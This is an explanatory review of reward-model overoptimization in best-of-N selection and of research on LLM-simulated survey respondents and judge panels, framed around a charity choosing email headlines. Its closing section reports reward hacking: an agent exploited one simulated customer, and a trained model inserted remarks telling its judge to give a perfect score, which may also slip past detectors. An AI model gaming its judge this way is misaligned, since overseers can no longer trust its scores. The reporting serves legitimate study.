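The law can't hold for every d, because it has gold reward falling without limit as d grows, whereas a click rate can't fall below zero. It also describes averages over many instructions, and a charity with one appeal has one pool of headlines, which may behave more like the riddle. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, with a learned reward model, best-of-N is close to the best possible method if success means how often the selected text beats an alternative, but not if success means average reward. A rule that wins narrowly nine times in ten and fails badly the tenth time has a high win rate but can have a low average reward. Average reward is the better measure for the charity, because it wants the most clicks in total.

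### How much data a large N needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they did not find a clean law for how much better. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law in which the achievable gain from selection grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence.

The K part is the ceiling from the previous section, which holds even for a perfect judge. The M part comes from how little a set of comparisons can reveal. Suppose every possible text has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, and only some fraction p of those will suit the task at hand. The data say nothing about any other text, so the best guess is that it is average. However clever the method, it can do no better than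 find the best of about 2pM texts. Putting the two ceilings together gives

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Adding data therefore brings the same slow growth as adding candidates. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 100 to 10,000 raises the data ceiling from 3.3 standard deviations to 4.5.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with ln(pM). Since K is close to ln N − 1, N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A charity that wants to go from 100 headlines to 1,000 needs about ten times as much human data for the increase to be worthwhile.

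The theory is much less definite about the right N. Its ceiling on the gain stops rising when K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), but the guaranteed gain stops growing at ln(p√(2M)), because the method behind the guarantee uses its comparisons to rank a small set of texts completely. Suppose the charity has 2,000 past comparisons and a tenth of them are relevant. The guaranteed gain stops growing at about 16 headlines and the ceiling at about 1,100, so the right N could be anywhere between.

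To test the law, they repeated the 2022 design with current models. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A generator wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions that people had typed into chatbots, and the researchers paired off the answers to get 300 comparisons per question. They trained proxies on as few as 600 comparisons (two questions) and as many as 300,000 (all 1,000). They then ran best-of-N on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, using many values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

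For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The peaks therefore grow very slowly with M, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the √(log M) result. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M, accounting for 98.9% and 97.2%.

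Real people are inconsistent, so the researchers also trained proxies on noisy labels. They drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The fit for the smallest proxy fell to 95.1%, slightly below plain log M at 95.4%, and the fit for the 1.7-billion proxy fell to 96.3%. The theory predicts the same growth under noise, but only with more comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that their noisy runs had too little data for the errors to average out. More data can average out random errors like these, but if a charity's past tests all came from Christmas appeals, adding more Christmas tests would not correct the bias.

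A user should expect worse results than the experiment's, for two reasons. The researchers picked the best N for each proxy by looking at gold rewards, which a user does not have. They also added data by adding questions, so the proxies with more comparisons were trained on a wider range of topics, and the experiment can't separate the value of quantity from that of variety. The results also match the theory less closely than the fits suggest. In the theory, a judge has no information about texts outside its comparisons, but every answer in the test was new to the proxies, which had to generalise from other questions. The fraction p represents that ability, and nobody has measured it.

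The theory also predicts no decline in quality as N grows. It assumes an ideal judge that rates unfamiliar texts as average, so raising N beyond what the data cover neither helps nor hurts. A real proxy will give an unfamiliar text a very high score, and a large N lowers quality by selecting such texts.

### Selecting compared with training

Gao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself, against the same proxies, and had to fit a different formula to the results:

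R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less gold reward than best-of-N, and its gold reward started to fall later. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because training can change a generator's style in ways that affect neither the proxy's score nor the gold model's, and every such change adds to the divergence. When they plotted gold reward against the proxy's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold, then reached a somewhat higher peak in gold reward.

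Theory supports this reading. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in the limit, best-of-N produces nearly the same output as the ideal solution of reinforcement learning under a KL constraint. Aouad and colleagues simulated that ideal by reweighting their pool of answers, and their law fitted almost as well as it had for best-of-N (99.1% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy). The large difference Gao and colleagues saw at equal KL probably comes from how training works in practice.

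In their experiments, adding a penalty for KL divergence, a standard precaution in reinforcement learning, made training stop sooner along the same curve but did not increase the gold reward at any given divergence. They warn that other settings might give a different result.

The peak also appears without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and runs with a loose limit on divergence peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a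 quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than either formula.

For someone choosing between the methods, the main difference is how easy it is to over-optimize. The divergence of best-of-N grows with the logarithm of N, so reaching 10 nats takes 60,000 candidates for every message sent. In reinforcement learning, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and a team can pass 10 nats by leaving a training job running. A charity that trained its headline-writing model against the panel, instead of selecting from the model's outputs, would lose the protection of needing so many candidates to diverge that far.

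### From reward models to simulated audiences

In these experiments, the "true" scores came from a neural network, and the proxies were neural networks trained on its labels. A proxy may learn another network's preferences more easily than people's. Gao and colleagues warn that the reward models may be too similar for their results to transfer. They also note that their design leaves out any difference between what the labels reward and what people really want. For both reasons, a charity would probably get worse results with real supporters than the published curves show.

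Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use mathematics and programming problems, which need no gold model because each answer is either right or wrong. They took 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator and scored them with six current reward models. As N grew, the share of selected answers that were correct rose steadily in some settings, levelled off in some and fell in others. The fall therefore isn't limited to the small models of 2022 or to synthetic truth, though it doesn't happen in every setting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four shapes the curve could take in theory: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a decline from the start.

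Yano and colleagues trace the falls to the spread of the scores. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With a small N the average decides who wins, and with a large N the spread does, because the most overrated wrong answer eventually outscores the best right one. If both sets of scores are normal, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the two draw level at about

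N = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, the crossover comes at about 260 candidates. If it is 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000. Here again, normally distributed errors do harm because their size depends on quality. The charity's panel would have this problem if it scored decent headlines consistently but rated a few bad ones very highly.

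A prompted persona panel differs from all these judges in a more basic way, because nobody fitted it to labels. The constants α and β come from proxies of known size trained on a known number of comparisons, and the panel has no such training comparisons to count. Taken literally, the ceiling in Aouad and colleagues limits a judge trained on no comparisons to zero gain. That is wrong for a prompted model, which has learned a good deal about people from its general training, so the theory describes a different kind of judge. We also can't assume that a panel resembles a large proxy just because its underlying model is large. The more robust proxies in these experiments were large, but they were also trained on the task. Gao and colleagues left out two tiny proxies that had learned almost nothing, because they did not follow the trend.

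Direct tests of prompted judges have given mixed results. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), general-purpose models picked the best of several answers to open-ended questions, and a separate model graded the winners. The gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 points at N = 40 and showed no sign of peaking. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model judge its own computer programs. Between N = 1 and N = 16, the share of winners that worked hardly changed (27% and 29%), but the gap between the share the model approved and the share that worked grew from 0.20 to 0.59. Both tests used far fewer candidates than the charity's thousand, so neither shows at what N a panel's picks would start to get worse.

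A judge can also be weak with only four candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 and compared the results with reference scores. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47 across all the answers, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from GPT-5 recognising that some prompts get better answers than others, which doesn't help it choose between answers to one prompt. Its picks captured 21% of the gain that a perfect judge would have achieved, somewhat less than the 27% that the normal model predicts from the within-prompt correlation.

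Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg instead asked it to compare two answers side by side and pick the better one, ties nearly disappeared, and its choices captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21% on the same pairs. Both figures are inflated because some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, and the improvement was less reliable when choosing among four. Gao and colleagues didn't have to deal with ties because a reward model gives almost every text a different score, but a charity that asks its panel for whole-number scores would have to.

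## How closely simulated respondents match real ones

A prompted panel has not been trained on the responses it is supposed to predict, so judging its accuracy requires comparing its answers with people's. Most such comparisons come from survey research, and they seem to contradict each other. Some report correlations of 0.85 or more with human results, while others find that simulated respondents pick the wrong favourite about half the time. Both can be right, because a panel that predicts which of two very different messages will work better may still be unable to predict which of two headlines for the same appeal will.

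### From a profile to a percentage

A silicon sample starts with a profile of a person. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers usually list a few background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, though some supply a person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. They then add the question and ask the model how this person would answer. If the charity wanted to know how much its supporters trust it with money, one prompt might describe a 67-year-old retired teacher and offer four answers from "completely" to "not at all".

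The researchers then either sample several replies or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that the percentages chat models stated matched human answers better than the probabilities the models assigned to the options internally. Researchers then add up the answers from all the profiles, weighted to match the real population, and compare the totals with a human survey. To simulate an experiment, they do this for each message and subtract one average from the other.

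Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon samples" in 2023, according to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). They gave GPT-3 the backstories of real participants in American surveys and found that its answers resembled those of similar people. But when Santurkar and colleagues compared models with American opinion polls the same year, they found liberal leanings that persisted when the prompt called for other views, according to Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*. In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues had models rate their warmth towards social groups. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, cite that study as evidence that models' answers cluster around a typical reply and vary far less than people's do, which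 many others have also found. These objections concern the slant and spread of opinion, so they don't establish whether a panel would put the charity's headlines in the right order.

### Predicting experiments

The most favourable evidence that simulated respondents can predict the effects of messages comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In each experiment, randomly chosen groups saw different material and then answered the same questions. GPT-4 simulated the participants in every group, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions.

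The version since published in Nature uses a slightly different archive but still finds a strong correlation. The correlation holds for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have remembered them. Bickley, an economist, points out in a commentary on the paper that GPT-4 estimated the effects at about twice their real size. Doubling every effect wouldn't change which headline ranked first. He also notes that averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

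The published paper adds a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy compares many treatments that serve the same purpose, which is much closer to the charity's problem. The correlations were lower in this archive, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Forecasts can correlate highly with real results within a single experiment if its effects differ enough. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 and 119 human experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

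Simulations are worse at reproducing interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, than main effects. For example, urgent headlines might work better on new donors than on regular ones. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

Training on past experiments helps models match human responses. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on individual responses from a collection of 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, the model's predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the human distribution than before training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

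### Simulating particular people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the profiles by having an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads one person's transcript and tries to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The researchers compare its answers with the person's own.

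An earlier version became known for the figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate in reproducing participants' answers as the participants themselves were when asked again two weeks later. This differs from the share of answers the simulations got right. The current version allows both measures to be calculated.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's first answers | As a share of the person's own consistency |
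|---|---|---|
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Simulated respondents built from interviews scored a widely cited 85% at matching real people's answers. On the same scale, predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%, and using demographic profiles, as most persona panels do, adds only one point. The interviews do add information about individuals, but a charity would have to interview its supporters to get it.

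Simulations of particular people are often called digital twins. Peng and colleagues found that twins tend to be generic, and Park and colleagues confirmed this for twins built from demographics. Those twins agreed with their own person 61% of the time, but agreed 75% of the time with a simulation that had been told nothing about the person. With the interviews and surveys added, twins agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time. A panel of demographic personas may therefore be more like one respondent asked many times than like a crowd. That would fit Maiorano's finding that ten personas ranked headlines no better than a single generic reader.

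Better profiles did not help predict behaviour. Participants also played five economic games for real money, and no prompted simulation predicted their choices noticeably better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. The simulations got the relative sizes of effects in five published experiments about right, with a correlation of 0.92, but a correlation from only five effects is very uncertain (by the usual calculation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.99). Even with interviews and surveys, the simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Twins built from demographics also showed a significant effect in the one experiment where people showed none.

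People's past choices may predict their future choices better than a biography does. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies. A model then predicted each annotator's next judgement from up to eight of their earlier ones. Adding the annotators' spoken reasons helped most. The best setup was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a judge given no information about the annotator.

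### What "90% of test-retest reliability" means

The Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs study by Maier and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its 90% figure, compares products rather than people. It used 57 surveys, each about one idea for a personal-care product. In each survey, 150 to 400 Americans rated how likely they were to buy the product, from 1 to 5. A simulated shopper with the same demographics as a real one saw the same product slide and replied in a sentence or two. Software then measured how close the reply was in meaning to five reference statements, one for each rating, and converted those similarities into a distribution over the five ratings.

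The 90% comes from comparing two correlations. The researchers randomly split each survey's participants into two halves and correlated the 57 average ratings from one half with those from the other. This human-to-human correlation estimates how closely the average ratings from a repeat of the surveys would match the original ones. The simulated averages had a correlation of about 0.72 with the human ones, which is 90% of the human-to-human correlation of roughly 0.8. The 90% is not the share of products that the simulation got right.

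A simulator could score above 100%. Both halves of a human survey contain chance error, but the predictions of a simulator that knew the true averages would contain none. Its correlation with one half would be √0.8, or 0.89, and it would score about 112%. The same reasoning suggests that the real simulator's correlation with the true averages was about 0.8, higher than the raw 0.72. That would be an excellent ρ for selection.

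Agreement would probably be lower for the charity. The researchers wrote and adjusted the reference statements using the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. The products also differed in obvious ways. A conventional statistical model that saw only the shoppers' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source reached 65% on products it had not been trained on, while the simulated shoppers reached 88% in the same test. Much of the agreement could therefore come from knowing that some categories are more popular than others, and headlines for a single appeal have no such differences.

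The same experiments show that a realistic average is only weakly related to a good ranking. In the table below, "similarity" compares the full distribution of simulated ratings with that of human ratings, and 1 means they are identical.

| Simulated shoppers | Similarity to human ratings | Score for ranking (the "90%" measure) | Average rating (people gave 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for a number | 0.26 | 82% | 3.0 |
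| GPT-4o, asked for a sentence | 0.88 | 90% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked for a sentence | 0.80 | 91% | 3.5 |
| The same, without demographics | 0.91 | 16% | 3.9 |

When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number, it nearly always gave a 3, while people mostly gave 4s and 5s. But it gave its occasional 2s to products people rated lower and its occasional 4s to products they rated higher. Gemini without demographics produced the most realistic ratings in the table but the worst ranking of products. (Other ways of converting its sentences into ratings raised its ranking score from 16% to as much as 64%, still far below the version with demographics.) Prompting the models to use the top of the scale also made their ratings more realistic and their rankings worse. A company that adjusted its simulated panel until the average ratings matched real ones could therefore make the rankings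 worse without noticing.

### Lower scores

Hu and colleagues built SimBench to test many models on the same questions. It combines 20 datasets, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality tests and opinion polls, and scores a model by how far its predicted shares are from the human ones:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from equal shares to people)

The distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. Suppose 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B. Equal shares are off by 30 points. A model that predicts 62% and 38% is off by 18 points, which is 40% less, so it scores 40. The benchmark averages the equal-shares distance over each dataset to avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Ten models scored below zero, which means their predictions were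 worse than assuming that every answer is equally popular.

These models are now old. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, was off by about 6 points on opinion surveys and 3 points on a set of new questions. These results can't be compared directly with SimBench's because the questions are different. Small errors can also be easy to achieve. In one of the paper's tests, its own simulator was off by 4.5 points when predicting how particular groups would answer, but using the national figure for every group gave an error of only 5.6 points.

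A low SimBench score doesn't rule out good selection. The model in the example above was 18 points off, but it still correctly predicted which option real respondents would favour most.

Kuric and colleagues directly tested whether simulated respondents have the same favourites as real ones. They used 29 design tests that organisations had run with 2,073 real participants. In the tests' 78 tasks, people chose among designs such as page layouts, notifications or pieces of copy. GPT-4.1's most popular choice matched the human one in 53% of tasks. The newer GPT-5.2 matched it in 65%, but the difference could be due to chance. The simulated respondents chose an average of 2.6 different designs per task, so most tasks probably offered two or three, and picking at random would have matched perhaps 40% of the time.

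People's choices are noisy too, so even a perfect simulator would not have reached 100%. The tests averaged about 71 participants. If the true split between two designs is 55 to 45, two groups of 71 people will name the same favourite only 68% of the time. The researchers don't report how often their human samples would have agreed, and without that figure 53% looks worse than it is. They also work for UXtweak, whose platform runs tests with human participants. But their result is the closest of these to the charity's task, and they found that models were particularly poor at identifying why one wording appealed to people more than another.

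The way the audience was described affected the results more than the amount of detail. Most of the simulations used one prompt that summarized the whole audience and requested 20 respondents at a time, and the answers differed significantly from the human ones in 44% of tasks. Simulating each person separately, as the charity's persona panel does, raised that figure to 91%, because nearly all the simulated people chose the same design. Removing the personal details from the audience summary made almost no difference.

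In another test, simulated users gave a misleading picture of which methods work. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two ways for a writing assistant to learn a user's style from the user's edits. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat a non-learning assistant after a single round. With people, one method brought no significant improvement over ten rounds. The other did bring improvement, but its users seemed to be getting tired and just deleting sentences. Only 30 people remained in the analysis, so the study suggests that simulations can mislead but doesn't reliably measure by how much.

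### Correlation across studies and ranking within a set

van Loon and Kanopka sum up the evidence by saying that silicon sampling sometimes comes close to human behaviour but is unreliable. Some of the apparent unreliability comes from comparing unlike statistics. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Validating language models as study participants*, objects to papers that find a moderate or high correlation with human results and go on to recommend simulated participants for research in general. For selection, a high correlation may not even answer the right question.

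Suppose the charity tests two panels on three appeals, with three headlines for each.

| Appeal | Real click rates (headlines 1, 2, 3) | Panel A predicts | Panel B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood relief | 3.0%, 3.1%, 3.2% | 3.2%, 3.1%, 3.0% | 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2% |
| School meals | 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2% | 2.2%, 2.1%, 2.0% | 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2% |
| Museum repairs | 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2% | 1.2%, 1.1%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2% |

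Across all nine headlines, Panel A's predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the real click rates, and Panel B's have a correlation of 0.10. But Panel A picks the worst headline for every appeal, and Panel B picks the best. Panel A correctly predicts that floods draw more clicks than museums, but that doesn't help someone who has already decided to write about the flood choose a headline.

Real panels are unlikely to be this extreme, but the 0.85 correlation that Hewitt and colleagues report comes from pooling effects across 70 experiments on different subjects. If the effects of the charity's headlines varied only a quarter as much as the effects in those experiments, and the panel's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.37. The errors might well shrink too, since a panel that overrates everything about floods makes the same mistake on every flood headline, and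 that mistake cancels out when the headlines are compared. The pooled correlation does not measure how much of the error would cancel.

*PRISM-X* shows the problem with real data. Its 530 participants each talked to four assistants and ranked them, and GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. When the simulated users judged the real conversations, estimates of the assistants' overall popularity correlated at 0.99 between real and simulated users, but the simulation put the wrong assistant first. The mistake would have mattered little, because people rated the top two only 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale, but a charity choosing among near-copies has to separate candidates that close. When the simulated users held their own conversations, the correlation was 0.98 and the order was right.

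The same simulations were poor at predicting individuals. They correctly identified a person's favourite assistant 40% of the time when they judged that person's own conversations and 32% of the time when they held new ones. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. This matters for a product that adapts to each user, but much less for a charity that sends everyone the same headline, because errors about individuals can cancel out in the average. How well simulations predict individuals is therefore weak evidence for or against using them for selection.

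The selection formula should use the correlation between simulated scores and real responses among candidates for the same task, calculated separately for each task and then averaged. In Landesberg's chatbot study, this was well below the overall correlation. How often the panel picks the human favourite is also relevant, but that figure counts a pick nearly as good as the favourite as a failure, the same as a disastrous one. The share of a perfect judge's gain that the panel's picks capture is more useful, but it still has to be measured at a realistic N. Kuric and colleagues gave their simulated respondents a handful of designs at a time, and *PRISM-X* used four assistants. These are too few to include the rare, badly overrated candidates that turn up among a thousand headlines.

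## Errors that simulated judges share

A charity that distrusts one simulated reader's score can average the scores of a thousand at little extra cost. Averaging reduces the errors that differ from judge to judge but not the errors they share, so if every persona overrates the same headline, the average will overrate it too.

### Why a larger panel stops helping

Suppose each judge's error on a headline has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c across the headlines in the pool. The variance of the average of J errors is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of cσ², so

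error variance of the average = σ² (c + (1 − c)/J)

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not change. With c at 0.5, ten judges reduce the error variance to 0.55 of a single judge's, and 1,000 judges reduce it to 0.50. The table shows the panel's resulting correlation with real response when each judge alone has a ρ of 0.3.

| c | Error variance, 10 judges | Error variance, 1,000 judges | Panel's ρ, 10 judges | Panel's ρ, 1,000 judges |
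|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If the judges' errors were independent, the average score from many mediocre judges would predict real response almost perfectly. But when the correlation between their errors (c) is 0.5, picking the best of 1,000 headlines gains 0.97 standard deviations of real response with one judge, 1.26 with ten and 1.32 with a thousand.

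Some shared errors don't harm the ranking. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) describes Zerhoudi's study of six survey simulators, which found that shared errors cancel when they affect two groups equally, but that agreement between the models can hide such errors. Shared errors harm the ranking when all the judges make them about some headlines and not others.

### How strongly the errors correlate

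The best measurement of shared errors across different models comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind would never raise that number above 2.6.

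The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap, even with weights set using the correct answers.

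Using judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 for pairs in the same model family to 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. People seem to share fewer errors, since ten human answers to the same questions carried as much information as four to six independent ones.

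Juries made up of one model asked repeatedly share more errors than juries of different models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of one Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of one MiniMax model. However many jurors are added, the Qwen3 jury is equivalent to little more than one independent juror, and the MiniMax jury to at most one and a half.

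Nobody appears to have published c for different personas of one model, which is the figure the charity needs. Personas share a model but not a prompt, so their errors should correlate less than those of a model asked the same thing again, though it is unclear how much less. The demographic twins that Park and colleagues built resembled one another, which suggests that c is high. Kohli's figure of 0.39 is only a rough guide even for panels of different models, because it comes from tasks with right answers and headlines don't have them.

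The charity needs real responses to estimate c, because its judges also agree when they are all right, and agreement alone doesn't reveal their errors. An average c can also hide the worst cases. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. A headline that every persona loves may therefore be the one with the invented deadline from the earlier example, and the panel's unanimity is only weak evidence against that.

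### Which candidates the known biases favour

Judges that prefer model-written text can skew the selection when a model writes some or all of the candidates. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues had models choose products, academic papers and films from descriptions written by either a person or a model. The models chose the option with the model-written description more often than people did. This bias counts against any headlines in the charity's pool that the fundraiser wrote. Even if a model wrote the whole pool, the bias can favour the headlines that sound most like a model.

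The bias toward longer answers is better measured. *When the Judge Changes* added harmless padding to answers and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Better judges had less of the bias, but none can be assumed free of it. Selection with a biased judge favours the wordiest candidate. A strict length limit mostly protects headlines from this, but the text of an email has more room for padding.

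Order effects are different because they depend on a candidate's position rather than its words. MiniMax changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the two answers. In Kohli's test of pairwise preferences, all nine judges tended to favour the first answer, despite instructions not to. If every judge sees the headlines in the same order, selection favours whichever came first, and adding judges doesn't help. But if each judge sees a fresh random order, the errors are independent and average out as the panel grows.

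Too little variety among personas favours headlines with broad, mild appeal. Suppose 1% of all supporters would click headline A, while headline B would get clicks from 3% of the fifth who are under 30 and 0.8% of the rest. B's overall rate is 1.24%, so on a list of 50,000 it would bring in 120 more clicks than A. A panel whose young personas respond like the older ones would choose A. Checking the panel's answers one question at a time may not reveal the problem. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that a simulated population can match people's answers to every question and still contain respondents whose combinations of answers no real person gives.

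Simulated people are also too positive. Jung and An cite a 2026 benchmark by Jiawei Chen and colleagues in which models drifted towards a "positive average person" when compared with logs of real behaviour. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training that makes models helpful, which also makes them act more like agreeable assistants. They also compared simulated customers with real ones on 165 customer-service tasks. Some of the most capable assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the least realistic customers, so a charity can't assume that the strongest available model makes the best audience.

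Simulated judges' positivity does the most damage when it leads them to understate objections. Liang Chen (2026) found that simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who ended up not buying. Suppose a headline's real response is its appeal minus the annoyance it causes. A pushy headline with an appeal of 10 and an annoyance of 8 is worth 2, and a plain one with an appeal of 5 and an annoyance of 1 is worth 4. A panel that registers half the annoyance scores them 6 and 4.5, and picks the pushy one. Simulated judges probably understate annoyance with headlines too, though perhaps not by half, since Chen studied purchases.

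Some biases are much narrower. Jung and An found that a prompted model with 8 billion parameters favoured headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked on less often. These biases are known because somebody thought to test for them, but training a model to score well with a simulated audience can reveal others that nobody had thought of.

### What models learned from simulated people

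Customer-service agents are a useful case because the reward can be objective. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle requests such as changing a booking, with a language model playing the customer. The reward depended on whether the agent left the database in the right state, so flattering a judge could not raise it. The agent could still learn to phrase its questions so that this particular simulated customer gave extra hints.

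Zeng and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter agents with customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2, using a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. The customers' replies were nearly predictable at 0.1 and varied much more at 1.0. The agent trained with predictable customers earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. Its performance held up throughout when DeepSeek also played the customers in the test. When GPT-4.1 played them, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with varied customers held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other agent.

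Part of what the first agent had learned was therefore specific to one simulator, and this did not show in its training scores. Varying the simulator's temperature helped, but no other kind of variation was tested. The test included no real customers and would have missed any trick that works on both DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. Kohli's correlations suggest that models share many weaknesses.

Models trained to maximize a judge's score can learn cruder tricks. Zhou and colleagues trained models to imitate people, with another language model as the judge. One task was a role-played social encounter, which the judge scored on several qualities, including the relationship between the characters. The trained model began to insert remarks meant for the judge, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. A detector found such remarks in 20% to 25% of outputs. Penalizing them brought the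 detected rate close to zero, but a model trained against a detector may also learn to write remarks that the detector misses.

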